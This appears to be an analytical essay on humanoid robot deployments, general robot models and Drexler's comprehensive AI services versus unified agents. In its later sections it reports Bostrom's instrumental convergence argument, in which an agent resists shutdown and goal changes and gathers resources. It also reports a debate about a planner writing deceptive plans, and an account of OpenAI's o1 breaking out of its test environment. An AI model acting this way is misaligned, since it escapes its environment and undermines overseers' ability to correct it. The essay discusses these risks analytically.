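Xiaomi's robot fails about twice as often as a person, 2% of the time instead of 1%. The seat-belt trial has the best speed result. At 12.9 seconds per cycle, the robot would make about 40% more parts per hour than the worker, although this compares the robot's fastest cycle with the worker's usual one. Xinhua gives no figure for a dedicated tapping machine, which is the more obvious way to automate that job.

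Aitu, the company behind the fabric robot, estimates that the robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, compared with the roughly five years Moulin gives for purpose-built warehouse robots. But Aitu is selling the robot, which is still on trial, and a robot trained on one fabric may struggle with another. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, because too much force deforms it and too little lets it slip.

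Gasgoo also describes robots that have moved from trials to regular production. Since March 2026, a robot that the carmaker SAIC-GM helped develop has worked on a battery line for the Buick E7, handling each unit in about two seconds. Another robot, the Galbot S1, has taken over picking and moving materials at the battery maker CATL. The S1 has two arms but travels on wheels, making it another working humanoid without legs.

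### Missing figures

Companies choose which results to publish and rarely publish failed pilots. Even an accurate result can mislead if it comes from an unusually good day. If the electronics robot made one mistake in every 1,000 tasks on average, it would still complete 2,283 tasks in a row without an error about one time in ten. A factory that ran the trial for a few weeks would probably have at least one perfect shift to report.

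Accuracy figures also leave out how much human help the robot needs. If Digit carries one tote a minute and fails with 2% of them, it fails a little more than once an hour. If a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure, one robot takes up about 10% of that person's time. At the same pace with a 10% failure rate, as in Xiaomi's sorting task, the robot would take up half. The labour saved depends heavily on how long each recovery takes, which none of these companies reports. Agility also does not explain what counts as a failure.

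The largest gap in the evidence for premise 3 is that none of these reports compares the robot with a specialised machine; any comparisons are with people. A humanoid could be cheaper than a worker and still cost more than a specialised machine for the same job. Securities filings are more trustworthy than press releases because US law penalises companies that mislead investors, but neither Agility's filing nor Figure's blog post settles whether a humanoid is the cheaper way to automate a job.

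### General bodies with one task each

Nearly all of these robots do one task at one station, although their owners are paying for bodies that could do many. Sellers describes the American and German deployments as one task in one controlled area, and Xinhua describes the Chinese ones similarly.

This may be how a general technology starts. A factory has little reason to give a robot a second job before the robot can do its first without supervision. Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 testing robots on individual processes and to start coordinating them across several tasks between 2028 and 2030. In IDC's figures, the share of humanoids going into real work rose from 16% to 30%, which fits that account.

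Some uses of a general body also appear only after a pilot has ended. Cang Yu, a vice president at Galbot's maker, says refitting a conventional line takes so long that the product model often changes again before the factory has recovered its money. A humanoid that quickly learned to work on the new model would avoid much of that cost, even if it did only one task at a time. Xiaomi and BMW have not reported how their robots handle such a change.

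On a less favourable reading, buyers are paying for generality they will never use. Balance, slim forearms and heavy batteries all add cost or failures, and a fixed arm with a gripper needs none of them. A robot confined to a guarded cell also can't walk to another job, however many jobs it could do. For Digit at least, detecting people reliably may matter more than better hands, because without it the robot has to stay in its cell.

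Industrial arms suggest an outcome between the two, since they could in principle do many jobs but usually do one. That versatility helps the maker, which can sell the same design to a welding shop and a bakery, but mostly doesn't help the individual buyer. Digit already follows this pattern. It moves totes for GXO, and its work for customers also includes machine tending and sorting, according to The Robot Report.

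Agility is not particularly committed to copying the human body either. In *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, O'Brien (2026) quotes Hurst telling investors that "we've never set out to build a machine that looks like a person." Digit 5 will have more human-like legs to help it lift heavy things from near the floor, but its hands will be interchangeable tools. Buyers could choose hands to suit the task, much as buyers of industrial arms choose tools now.

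Humanoids could therefore sell in large numbers without confirming premise 3 in RethinkX's sense, in which one robot moves between many tasks. To tell whether robots are being used this way, it would help to know how many tasks each one does in a normal month and how much its second task costs to set up compared with its first.

### Plans and forecasts

Gartner is the most cautious forecaster. In January 2026 it predicted that through 2028, fewer than 100 companies would take humanoids beyond the experimental stage and fewer than 20 would use them in production in manufacturing or supply chains. Gartner analyst Abdil Tunca said the technology was "far from meeting expectations for versatility and cost-effectiveness." The firm expects purpose-built wheeled robots to do better than humanoids in busy warehouses for now.

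Gartner's forecast counts companies, so a few very large orders would be compatible with it. Agility reports more than $300 million in committed orders for Digit 5, all from one unnamed customer that has signed a three-year contract for 1,000 robots. That is about $300,000 per robot, or roughly three years' rent. The orders depend on Agility meeting milestones. The company plans to deploy around 800 of the new robots in 2027 and to have 7,000 in use by 2030.

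Tesla's plans are far larger. It began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in the last quarter of 2026, and Elon Musk told investors it would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That rate would be about a million a year, more than all the industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. It is also more than IDC expects the entire humanoid industry to ship in 2030. In April, IDC (2026) forecast that 2030 shipments would pass 510,000, and by October it had raised its forecast to more than 750,000. Tesla expects to start selling Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027.

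GXO's agreement with Apptronik, another American humanoid maker, is the most informative plan for premise 3. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes trials of Apptronik's Apollo robot from 2027 in picking, packing, sorting, and moving cases and totes. If the robots meet agreed productivity and safety targets, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 of them over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. They will assess each use separately, so Apollo could meet the targets in several uses even if each robot is then permanently assigned to only one. GXO would learn much more about the value of a general body if the same robots packed in the morning and moved totes in the afternoon.

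## General control software in many kinds of body

In *GR00T N1* (2025), which introduces its model for humanoids, NVIDIA comes close to stating premise 4: "General-purpose robots need a versatile body and an intelligent mind." Experiments with gripper arms also test the converse, that a general model needs a human-shaped body.

### How a model turns images into movements

Many general robot models are vision-language-action models. Each starts as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text, mostly from the web, to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Engineers then train it to control a robot. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain how this works in π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Suppose someone asks the robot to tidy a spice rack:

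1. The robot's cameras supply images and the instruction arrives as text. The network converts both into the same kind of internal numbers.
2. The model outputs a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the spice bottle", and takes those words as extra input for the next step.
3. It predicts a chunk of movements covering the next *H* time steps. Each time step is a list of 16 numbers: six for the position and angle of each gripper, one for how far each gripper is open, and two for the motion of the base.
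4. The motors carry out the movements, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats.

The model is a probability distribution *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>t:t+H</sub> | *o*<sub>t</sub>, *l*<sub>t</sub>) over series of movements *a*, given the current images *o* and the instruction *l*, where *θ* stands for the network's adjustable weights. People produce the training data by steering robots through tasks by remote control. Training then adjusts *θ* to make the movements those people chose more probable, a method called behaviour cloning. The model can output movements as tokens, the way a language model outputs pieces of words, or a small additional network can refine random numbers into a smooth movement. π0.5's training uses both methods.

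Such a model learns from three kinds of data. Web images and text teach it what a spice bottle looks like but contain no movements. Recordings of steered robots contain exact movements, but someone has to operate a robot for every hour recorded. Videos of people are much easier to collect, but software has to estimate the movements from the images. Kareer and colleagues tracked 17 points on each hand and treated part of the hand as a gripper. They did not estimate how far this imaginary gripper was open, so the model learned to open and close its grippers from robot data alone.

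Humanoids need some extra control software. Figure's *Helix* describes a real-time control network that outputs movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the next version added a learned layer for stable, natural whole-body motion, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. A robot on a stable wheeled base needs that layer much less, so part of what a humanoid's software has to learn comes from having legs rather than from doing many tasks.

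According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, a vision-language-action model maps images directly to motor commands without predicting what will happen next. Some newer models, called world action models, also predict what the robot's cameras will see as it moves, which AWS says makes the robot's handling of objects steadier.

### The data argument for a human shape

Humanoid makers hope to use recordings of people to make up for the shortage of robot data. People are filmed constantly, and a robot with a similar body could in principle copy their movements directly, while one with a very different body would first need some way to translate them.

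Figure has invested heavily in this idea. Its *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes, to record people's behaviour in Brookfield's buildings. It also reports that Helix learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. This is useful, but wheeled robots need to navigate too, and the result does not depend on having humanlike arms.

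The argument also tends to overstate how much useful video already exists. Kareer and colleagues distinguish their recordings from YouTube video because theirs include explicit data on hand movements. Their collectors wore a camera on the head and usually one on each wrist, kept their hands in view and repeated each task many times. Reviewers rejected about 10% of the recordings. Collecting data this way is still cheaper than steering a robot, but somebody has to organise and pay for it.

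### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

In September 2026, Figure tested its approach with a new model, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered. Its Figure 03 humanoid robots had to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version without the human-behaviour data.

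Both versions had the same architecture and trained on the same examples of the three chores, which Figure had collected elsewhere. One started from random weights, while the other had first trained on Index, Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. The toys, towels and bedding in the trial did not appear in the examples of the chores, and staff scattered them without fixed positions. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the evaluation was blind.

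The scoring was strict. The robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in the basket, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. A Korean summary on a forum for AI developers, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), gives the counts:

| Chore | Without human-behaviour data | With human-behaviour data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
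| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All trials | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the baseline as 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

All-or-nothing scoring magnifies differences. If the robot deals with 14 toys and each is an independent attempt, clearing all of them 40% of the time requires a success rate of about 94% per toy, while clearing them 5% of the time requires about 81%. So an eightfold improvement in finished rooms could come from a much smaller improvement per toy. For the same reason, the chance of finishing every chore falls as the list gets longer. If success at each chore is independent, the robot would complete all three in a row only about one time in six.

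A more serious limit of the comparison is that the baseline had no pretraining, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model that had already learned from other data. The trial therefore measures how much Figure's human data helps compared with no pretraining, but not how much of that gain web data or recordings from other robots would have produced. Figure did compare Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained in the place where it was tested. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much task data.

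None of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, which suggests that the robot benefited from broad experience and not only from practicing those chores. But a small share of a huge dataset can still be a lot of practice. 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese business report on the trial, says Index now grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, 1.9% of one day's recordings would be more than 950 hours.

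Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest dataset eight times the size of the smallest. The models' error in predicting the robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling of the data, and Figure could accurately forecast the largest model's error from the smaller ones. This is encouraging for the company's plan to collect more data. But lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean that a robot will finish more chores, and Figure says it has not solved general-purpose humanoid robotics.

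### Does one body need one model?

Helix 2.5 is less of a single general model than the headline result suggests. Figure fine-tuned one pretrained model separately for each of three chores, so the same kind of body used a different specialised policy, with its own fixed weights, for each one.

This weakens the literal form of premise 4. A robot could store a policy for each chore and load whichever one it needs. The policies' success depended on shared pretraining, since policies trained on the same chore examples without it nearly always failed. On this evidence, a general body needs broad training, but the software running at any moment can be narrow.

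With a library of policies, however, each new chore needs its own examples and fine-tuning, so the robot can only do what somebody has prepared it for. That may be acceptable in a factory, where an engineer can add a task every few months, but it doesn't suit a household where people want to ask for something unusual at short notice. Premise 4 is strongest where owners can't list the tasks in advance, which is also where a general-purpose body is most worth having.

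At the other extreme, a humanoid with a single fixed job, like the one at BMW, hardly needs a general model, except perhaps to make the robot easier to teach.

### What gripper arms learned from people

Kareer and colleagues tested the data argument on robots that look much less like people. Their target robots were ARX arms with grippers instead of hands, some on a mobile base, and they used a different arm, the UR5, for comparison. If a robot has to resemble a person to learn from recordings of people, these robots should have gained little.

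Each test included something that appeared only in the human recordings. The robot data for the egg task, for example, showed robots packing eggs into cartons, while the human recordings showed people sorting eggs by colour. The researchers collected 14 hours of human recordings for the four main tasks and mixed them half and half with data from the most similar robot task.

| Task | Shown only in human recordings | Robot data only | With human recordings |
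| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tidying spices | A new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice and dresser figures count completed tasks, and the other two count correctly placed objects. In a fifth task, sorting tools into a toolbox and latching the lid, human recordings raised the score by 59 percentage points. Each experiment involved only 20 to 40 attempts, so the dresser result could represent as few as five additional successes, but the gains in all five tasks together are more convincing than any single result.

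The gains depended on what the model had learned beforehand. The researchers repeated the four main tests with models trained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of places and tasks in the target robots' data. At 0% and 25%, adding human recordings did not help. On the dresser task, it did not help at 50% either and may have made the robot slightly worse. Clear gains appeared at 75% and 100%, and grew when the training also included many other kinds of robot.

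The model's internal representations offer a possible explanation. The network represented human and robot examples of the same task very differently when it had little robot training, but the representations overlapped after more varied training. Physical Intelligence notes that the human recordings were the same each time, so the overlap came only from the larger and more varied robot data.

This is a problem for the data argument. Arms with grippers can learn from people, and experience with other robot bodies makes them better at it. In the experiments, human recordings also behaved much like data from another robot. For table clearing, the ARX robot benefited from both the human recordings and 400 demonstrations on the UR5, which took about seven and a half hours, but neither helped as much as data from the ARX itself.

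Part of the argument still holds, because the gripper arms mostly learned which steps to take and gained less dexterity. In the spice task, reasoning errors such as attempting the wrong step ended 39% of attempts without human recordings and only 6% with them. Dexterity errors, such as a missed grasp, fell only from 29% to 23%. Egg sorting was the exception, where the recordings mainly reduced dexterity errors. The pattern fits Brooks's complaint that video leaves out much of what hands do. A robot with five fingers might learn more dexterity from the same recordings because it could copy each finger, but these experiments did not include one.

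The two studies seem to disagree about whether human data is useful without a lot of varied robot data. Figure pretrained on human behaviour alone and saw a large gain. Kareer and colleagues saw none until they had trained on varied robot data. The amounts of human data are hardly comparable, though, since Index currently gains 14 hours of recordings every 24 seconds. Figure also used its human data earlier in training, and its robot is more like a person. Any of these could explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the robot's shape, somebody would have to train a humanoid and a gripper robot on the same human recordings and compare how much each improved.

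### One model for several bodies

Training one model on several kinds of robot is now common. Kareer and colleagues describe it as a theme of recent vision-language-action models, and π0.5 learned from many robots besides the ones in their tests. A newer model from Physical Intelligence can fold laundry with a robot that had no training on the task.

In October 2026 the start-up Dream Labs released Dream-1, a world action model. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) says a customer can connect a new two-armed robot with simple grippers and have it start on tasks without demonstrations or fine-tuning. The service starts at $3 an hour, and the company says a capable pair of arms can now cost as little as $2,000. Spread over 2,000 hours of use, the arms would add $1 an hour, bringing the cost of hardware and control to about $4 an hour before set-up, supervision and repairs. The average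 humanoid costs about 15 times as much as those arms.

A low hourly price is useful only if the robot finishes the work, and a start-up's launch announcement is weak evidence that it does. The claim also covers only similar bodies. Two arms with parallel grippers can make much the same movements whoever manufactures them, and transferring a model from those arms to a legged robot with fingers is a larger step. But even this limited transfer would help the makers of cheap arms, who would no longer need to collect a large dataset for each new design before anyone could use it.

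Some robot models now come from companies that did not start in robotics. Black Forest Labs, known for its image generators, trained its FLUX 3 model on video, images and audio and then adapted it to control robots. Most of that training can be done without owning a humanoid or any other robot. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), the resulting model has the highest success rate on RoboLab-120, a leaderboard for robot control. It has 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), less than half as many as the previous best open model.

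### Where specialised models hold on

General models still face competition from models trained for one kind of work. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, argues that general robot models can do tasks such as folding laundry and operating a toaster, but that their published success rates fall well short of what industry needs. In January 2025 it launched its own model, PRIME-1, trained on 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of its robots' work in real warehouses. The company uses PRIME-1 for 3D perception, picking packages and checking quality.

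Ambi stands to gain from this argument, and robot models have improved much since it launched PRIME-1. Still, a model that completes 56% of household trials would be too unreliable for a sorting line. A company that needs one task done thousands of times a day has good reason to train a model on that task alone.

Amazon's DeepFleet is an even narrower example. It predicts how mobile robots will interact on a warehouse floor, which helps assign tasks to the robots and route them around congestion. Amazon says this has made its robot fleets 10% more efficient, a gain worth a lot of money across so large a fleet. Amazon also owns the records of robot traffic that are very useful for this job, while experience of folding towels would be no use.

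Neither company reports a direct comparison with a current general model, so these cases show that specialised models are commercially useful, but not that they beat the best alternative. Both companies also took methods that had produced general models elsewhere and applied them to a single domain. PRIME-1 uses a transformer, as language models do, and Amazon calls DeepFleet a foundation model.

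Speed used to be another advantage of specialised controllers, but reliability now seems the better reason to specialise. Black Forest Labs says the best reasoning systems plan and generalise well, but their size and response time limit their use in robots. A large model may take too long to react to a slipping cup. Helix avoids this delay with its separate network for real-time control, and Figure says it matches the speed of single-task policies.

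### Why AI models became general

Robots were late to adopt general models, though they should have led the move if human surroundings had caused it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had no camera or body. It learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large and varied collection. It could then translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, without separate training for each task.

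Transfer between tasks made broad training worthwhile. In 2021 Google researchers fine-tuned a language model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 text datasets, all phrased as instructions. The model became better at kinds of task the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. Kareer and colleagues cite this research as part of their inspiration, and their own result is similar, except that the benefit depended on the variety of the training data instead of the size of the model.

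Developers also had a financial reason to build general models, since one expensive training run could serve people who wanted code, translations or legal summaries.

Robotics researchers then built vision-language-action models on networks that others had already trained on images and text, so much of these models' generality comes from that earlier training. By October 2026, some developers were merging robotics completely with language and image modelling. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) describes a single network with 19 billion parameters that handles text, images, video and robot actions. Reka says it chose this design because passing work between specialised models adds delay and loses context, a reason unrelated to the shape of buildings.

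Human surroundings do matter in two less direct ways. General models learn from text, pictures and video that people made, mostly about human life, so the range of human activity determines much of what the models can do. Variety in the physical world also creates demand for general robot models. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, because every home has different objects in different places.

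But that variety is separate from the fit to the human body described in premise 1. A bungalow with wide doors and no stairs would suit a wheeled robot and still be full of unfamiliar objects.

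## Single agents or many bounded services

A general model does not have to work as an agent. The model behind a translation app may encode broad knowledge of the world, but it turns one text into another and then stops. Premise 5 is that a general model in a general-purpose body will be an agent.

The most detailed alternative comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent improves itself until people can no longer control it. Drexler argued that AI could match and then exceed people at every task without anyone building such an agent.

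### How services could add up to general intelligence

Drexler's services are bounded tasks that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. Translation is his main example. Knowing more chemistry, history and psychology would help a system translate better, but its task would still end once it had translated the text. A system can therefore have broad knowledge and a narrow goal.

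The difference between single agents and bounded services matters because of an argument about risk that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any long-term goal has reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and stop people from changing its goal, because all of these make success more likely. Drexler points out that the argument applies to goals about the future. A system that only has to translate one sentence gains nothing by acquiring a data centre, however intelligent it is.

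A collection of services would never become general if people had to build each one by hand. Drexler's solution is that building a new service can itself be a service. An unfamiliar request might go through these steps:

1. One service interprets the request and asks the client about anything unclear.
2. Another looks for an existing service that fits. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as long lists of numbers, arranged so that similar ones are close together. The system then picks the service nearest to the task. Search methods in 2017 could already find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million items in milliseconds.
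3. If nothing is close enough, a development service trains a new system, perhaps starting from the nearest match.
4. If that fails, broader research services look for a better network design, training method or dataset.
5. Other services test the new system, monitor it in use and upgrade it.

In what Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, each service does a bounded task and none needs every skill, but the collection can learn to do new things indefinitely. Drexler regards that ability as general intelligence. AI could also improve very quickly this way without any system rewriting itself, because the services that build a system are separate from it.

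Drexler then argues that a unified agent would add very little. Customers want particular results, such as a proof, a spacecraft design or a safe drive, and none of these requires every ability. A unified agent would need all the abilities of the separate services and a way to coordinate them, so combining them hides the complexity without reducing it. Separate services are also easier to test, and a client can ask one service for a plan and a rival service to criticise it.

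He also expected efficiency to keep services narrow, because abilities that a task doesn't need cost money to include. He thought an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers.

Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, extends the comparison to the human body. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun. Alexander thought engineers would probably divide up intelligence the same way. Humanoid makers are trying to put several of those abilities back into one body, so if premise 3 is right, the analogy fails even for physical machines.

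### Agents as one kind of product

Drexler includes agents among the things that AI services would produce, though people sometimes read him as predicting a world without them. His clearest example is the self-driving car, which plans and acts on its own but learns from experience pooled across a fleet. If *N* cars send their experience to a central developer, the fleet gathers experience *N* times as fast as one car would, and the training cost per car falls to 1/*N* of the total. Every car then downloads the same improved software. Humanoid makers follow this pattern when they pool recordings from many people and robots, train a model, and load it into all their machines.

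In a chapter on physical skills, Drexler accepts that a robot may need something like curiosity, and a lot of open-ended exploration, to learn to cope with complicated surroundings. But he argues that learning human-like skills does not give a machine human-like life goals, and that developers can train a system by exploration and then use its skills for bounded tasks. He also thinks such skills bring special risks, because flexible machines could compete with people in places from industrial parks to battlefields.

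So a general-purpose humanoid fits into comprehensive AI services, even if it runs an agent. Drexler considers it unnecessary to build a single system that has all the abilities, modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals. This makes premise 5 ambiguous. If it means that general robots will plan and act for themselves for a few hours, as Figure's Brett Adcock imagines them doing with the laundry, Drexler doesn't dispute it. He disagrees only if it means that general ability requires one lasting agent with broad goals.

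Drexler also admitted there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expected somebody to build general agents eventually unless others actively prevented it, partly because so many people want to do so.

### Strong services and weak ones

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agrees that services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do everything. But he thinks a powerful service is hard to make safe, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

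Ngo gives writing his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that did the writing. He accepts that an advanced AI may have modules, but modules need not be services, just as the lobes of the human brain aren't. He also expects training to find better modules than people could specify.

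One of Drexler's own examples fits Ngo's point rather well. In a 2017 translation system, a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few of several thousand small networks, called experts, which specialised during training. Drexler cites this as evidence that specialisation is natural. But training determined what each expert did, often in ways that would seem peculiar to a person, so nobody could order an expert's work as a separate service.

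How well a divided task works depends heavily on how much is lost when one service passes work to another. Suppose a job involves 20 handovers, and each loses something essential 2% of the time. The job then succeeds only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If a checking service corrects nine out of ten of these errors, the success rate rises to about 96% (0.998²⁰). A single agent avoids the handovers, but it also lacks the natural points they provide for something else to check the work. Either design could work better, depending on how much the handovers lose and how good the checks are.

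Ngo also asks what would coordinate the services. A coordinator that could combine them for any task would need a broad understanding of the world, and might have to run for a long time to carry out and monitor complex plans. It could become the kind of agent that Drexler wanted to make unnecessary. Drexler would presumably build the coordinator from bounded services too, so the question is again whether bounded services can be competitive.

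Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, is more sympathetic to Drexler's report. His summary of it, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, recommends looking at how people develop AI instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will appear. In reply to Ngo, Shah argued that time limits could remove much of the danger. A system whose goals extend only an hour ahead has little reason to seize resources it can't use in that time. A long project could be split between a planner that spends an hour writing a plan and an executor that carries out the next step. Both would be bounded, but together they could complete work that takes years.

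The weakness of this answer is that limiting how long a system runs doesn't limit how long its effects last. A planner that runs for only an hour can still write a ten-year plan that involves deceiving people. When another participant in the discussion raised this, Shah agreed that he had put the point wrongly. The dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan rather than the planner, which he thought would make them easier to deal with, though he couldn't say exactly why. Shah and Ngo agreed that their disagreement depends largely on how well complex tasks can be divided.

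They also disagreed about how much control people would keep. Shah compared a chief executive with an AI adviser to a driver who nearly always follows a map app but checks that it isn't leading onto a closed road. Ngo thought such an executive would be more like a board of directors, with the AI running the company. He expected firms to remove people who can't improve on the AI's decisions, and then perhaps to give the whole system an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

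### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues on economic grounds that AI tools, which only give answers and leave people to act, will lose to agents. In Branwen's view, an agent is worth more commercially because it can act without waiting for a person. It can also become more intelligent because it can choose what data to gather, how long to spend on a problem, and when to use outside software or a database. Branwen therefore calls a world that uses only tools a "highly unstable equilibrium."

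A robot illustrates the claim about intelligence. If the label is on the underside of a box, a robot that can decide to turn the box over will do better than one that has to work from whatever the camera shows. Alexander raises a similar doubt about Drexler, noting that people constantly choose what to look at, which books to read and whose advice to ask for. He wonders whether AI can keep improving without doing this too. But turning over a box takes a few seconds, so this argument supports giving systems choices within a task, not goals that last a year.

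Events since 2019 support the commercial part of the argument. Branwen later recalled that in 2020 people took only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it run by itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says companies went on to make AI act more like an agent because their users wanted it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers can't choose to build a docile tool, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Their example is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The example counts against relying on time limits, because the model took a step its developers had not intended during a bounded task with a definite end.

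Some defenders of tools reply that tools and agents complement each other more than they compete. A model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict a huge fixed dataset, without acting, and an agent can then use that model. This described models better in 2023 than it does now, because developers have since put much more effort into training them by trial and error on long tasks. It still explains why the same model can answer one question for one customer and work for hours for another.

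RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses two boundary scenarios for economic modelling, one restricted to assistive tools and the other with autonomous, self-replicating agents. Services that may act, but only within a single task, fall between the two, as do most robots now in use.

### What the report missed

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the report's biggest omission was foundation models, which many services now share. The report gave him the impression of a world where developers train a separate model for each task, starting with the cheapest, though he allowed that Drexler might not have intended this.

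He illustrated the difference with invented prices. Automating each task separately costs $1 trillion per task, while a general model costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task, but for 100 tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion and the shared model costs about $1.1 trillion. Once someone has paid for the general model, automation could spread quickly across the economy rather than slowly, task by task.

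Barnett still expected specialised versions, because a large general model costs more to run. A translation model doesn't need the abilities of a chief executive, so a company could adapt the general model to translation and then shrink it. Figure took the first of these steps when it tuned separate policies for household chores. Each policy is a bounded service in Drexler's sense, although all come from the same pretrained model.

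Drexler reviewed his own report in 2023. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He said this significantly weakened, but did not defeat, his argument that a unified agent would be more complex than a set of services. General agents also seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he now considered their development likely.

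He argued that general ability makes it easier to create systems with focused roles, since developers can adapt one model to many jobs. He still knew of no persuasive reason to think that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable or safer than a group of task-focused systems, which he had begun to call an open agency. In an open agency, some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and task-focused systems carry it out in steps.

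### Teams of agents in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind discussed a similar possibility, which they called patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence). They argued that general capability may first appear in groups of agents that have complementary skills but are not general individually. For example, an agent that can't analyse a company's accounts could pay another agent to do it.

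Their picture differs from Drexler's in that the parts are agents rather than mainly bounded services, and nobody has to design the whole. Agents from different companies could start to trade and delegate tasks to each other. Drexler insisted that a group of agents is not the same as one big agent, because a client can always consult a competitor within the group. But he also warned that services could interact in unintended ways and start to behave like an agent, and he thought this needed more study.

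By late 2026 AI companies sell their general models as agents, and customers often run several at once. One may plan the work while others do parts of it and another checks the results. In an early example that Anthropic described in June 2025, a lead agent split a research question among other agents, which searched at the same time. On the company's internal test, the system did 90% better than a single agent. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic thought they were less suitable for most programming, where the parts of a task depend more on each other.

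That result partly supports both sides. Dividing the work helped a lot when the parts were fairly independent, as Drexler expected, but helped less when every agent needed to know what the others knew, which was Ngo's concern about his essay. Models have improved greatly since then, so the range of tasks that benefit from being divided has probably changed.

Drexler's forecasts have had mixed success overall:

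| What Drexler expected in 2019 | How it looks in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Separate systems for tasks as different as translation and path planning | Wrong: one model can translate a text and write a program that plans a path |
| No compelling advantage in training one system on very different tasks | Mostly wrong: broad training helps with many tasks, including robot control |
| Agents as one product among many | Right, but agents are more important than he expected |
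| Complex work divided between roles | Largely right, but the same model often fills several roles |
| Central training, with copies sent to many machines | Right for most AI, including humanoids |
| Little practical reason to build agents with open-ended goals | Unsettled |

The second row is a little harsh on Drexler. He mainly doubted that one system could learn both witty conversation and skilful driving through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success. Developers avoided that problem by first training models to predict text and images, and using rewards later. But he also wrote that it was hard to imagine what generalisation by a single system across all of human knowledge "could even mean", and language models have since given us a fairly good idea of what it means.

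He was wrong mostly about how developers make AI and right about how people use it. He expected narrow jobs to lead to narrow systems, but a company can give the same general model different narrow jobs by changing its instructions, the information it receives and the actions it may take. One general model can therefore provide many bounded services, which makes premise 5 weaker than it first appears. Even if every robot runs a general model, somebody has to decide whether to give it one task or a long-term goal.

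### One humanoid in a warehouse and a house

A humanoid robot can make dozens of decisions during a job and still be providing a service. Suppose a warehouse scheduler tells one to take a crate from bay 3 to the conveyor within three minutes. The robot has to find the crate, choose a grip and walk around a pallet that someone has left in the aisle. Once the crate is on the conveyor, the robot reports back, deletes its record of the job and waits. If it fails, the scheduler decides what happens next.

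The warehouse then sells the robot to a family, who tell it to keep their house in order for a year. Its motors, hands and trained model are the same as before, but almost everything about the job is different:

| | Moving a crate | Keeping a house in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the goal ends | After one delivery or three minutes | After a year |
| What the robot remembers | Nothing from earlier orders | Where things belong, what has broken, what the family likes |
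| What it may do | Lift crates in one aisle | Enter every room, unlock the door, order supplies |
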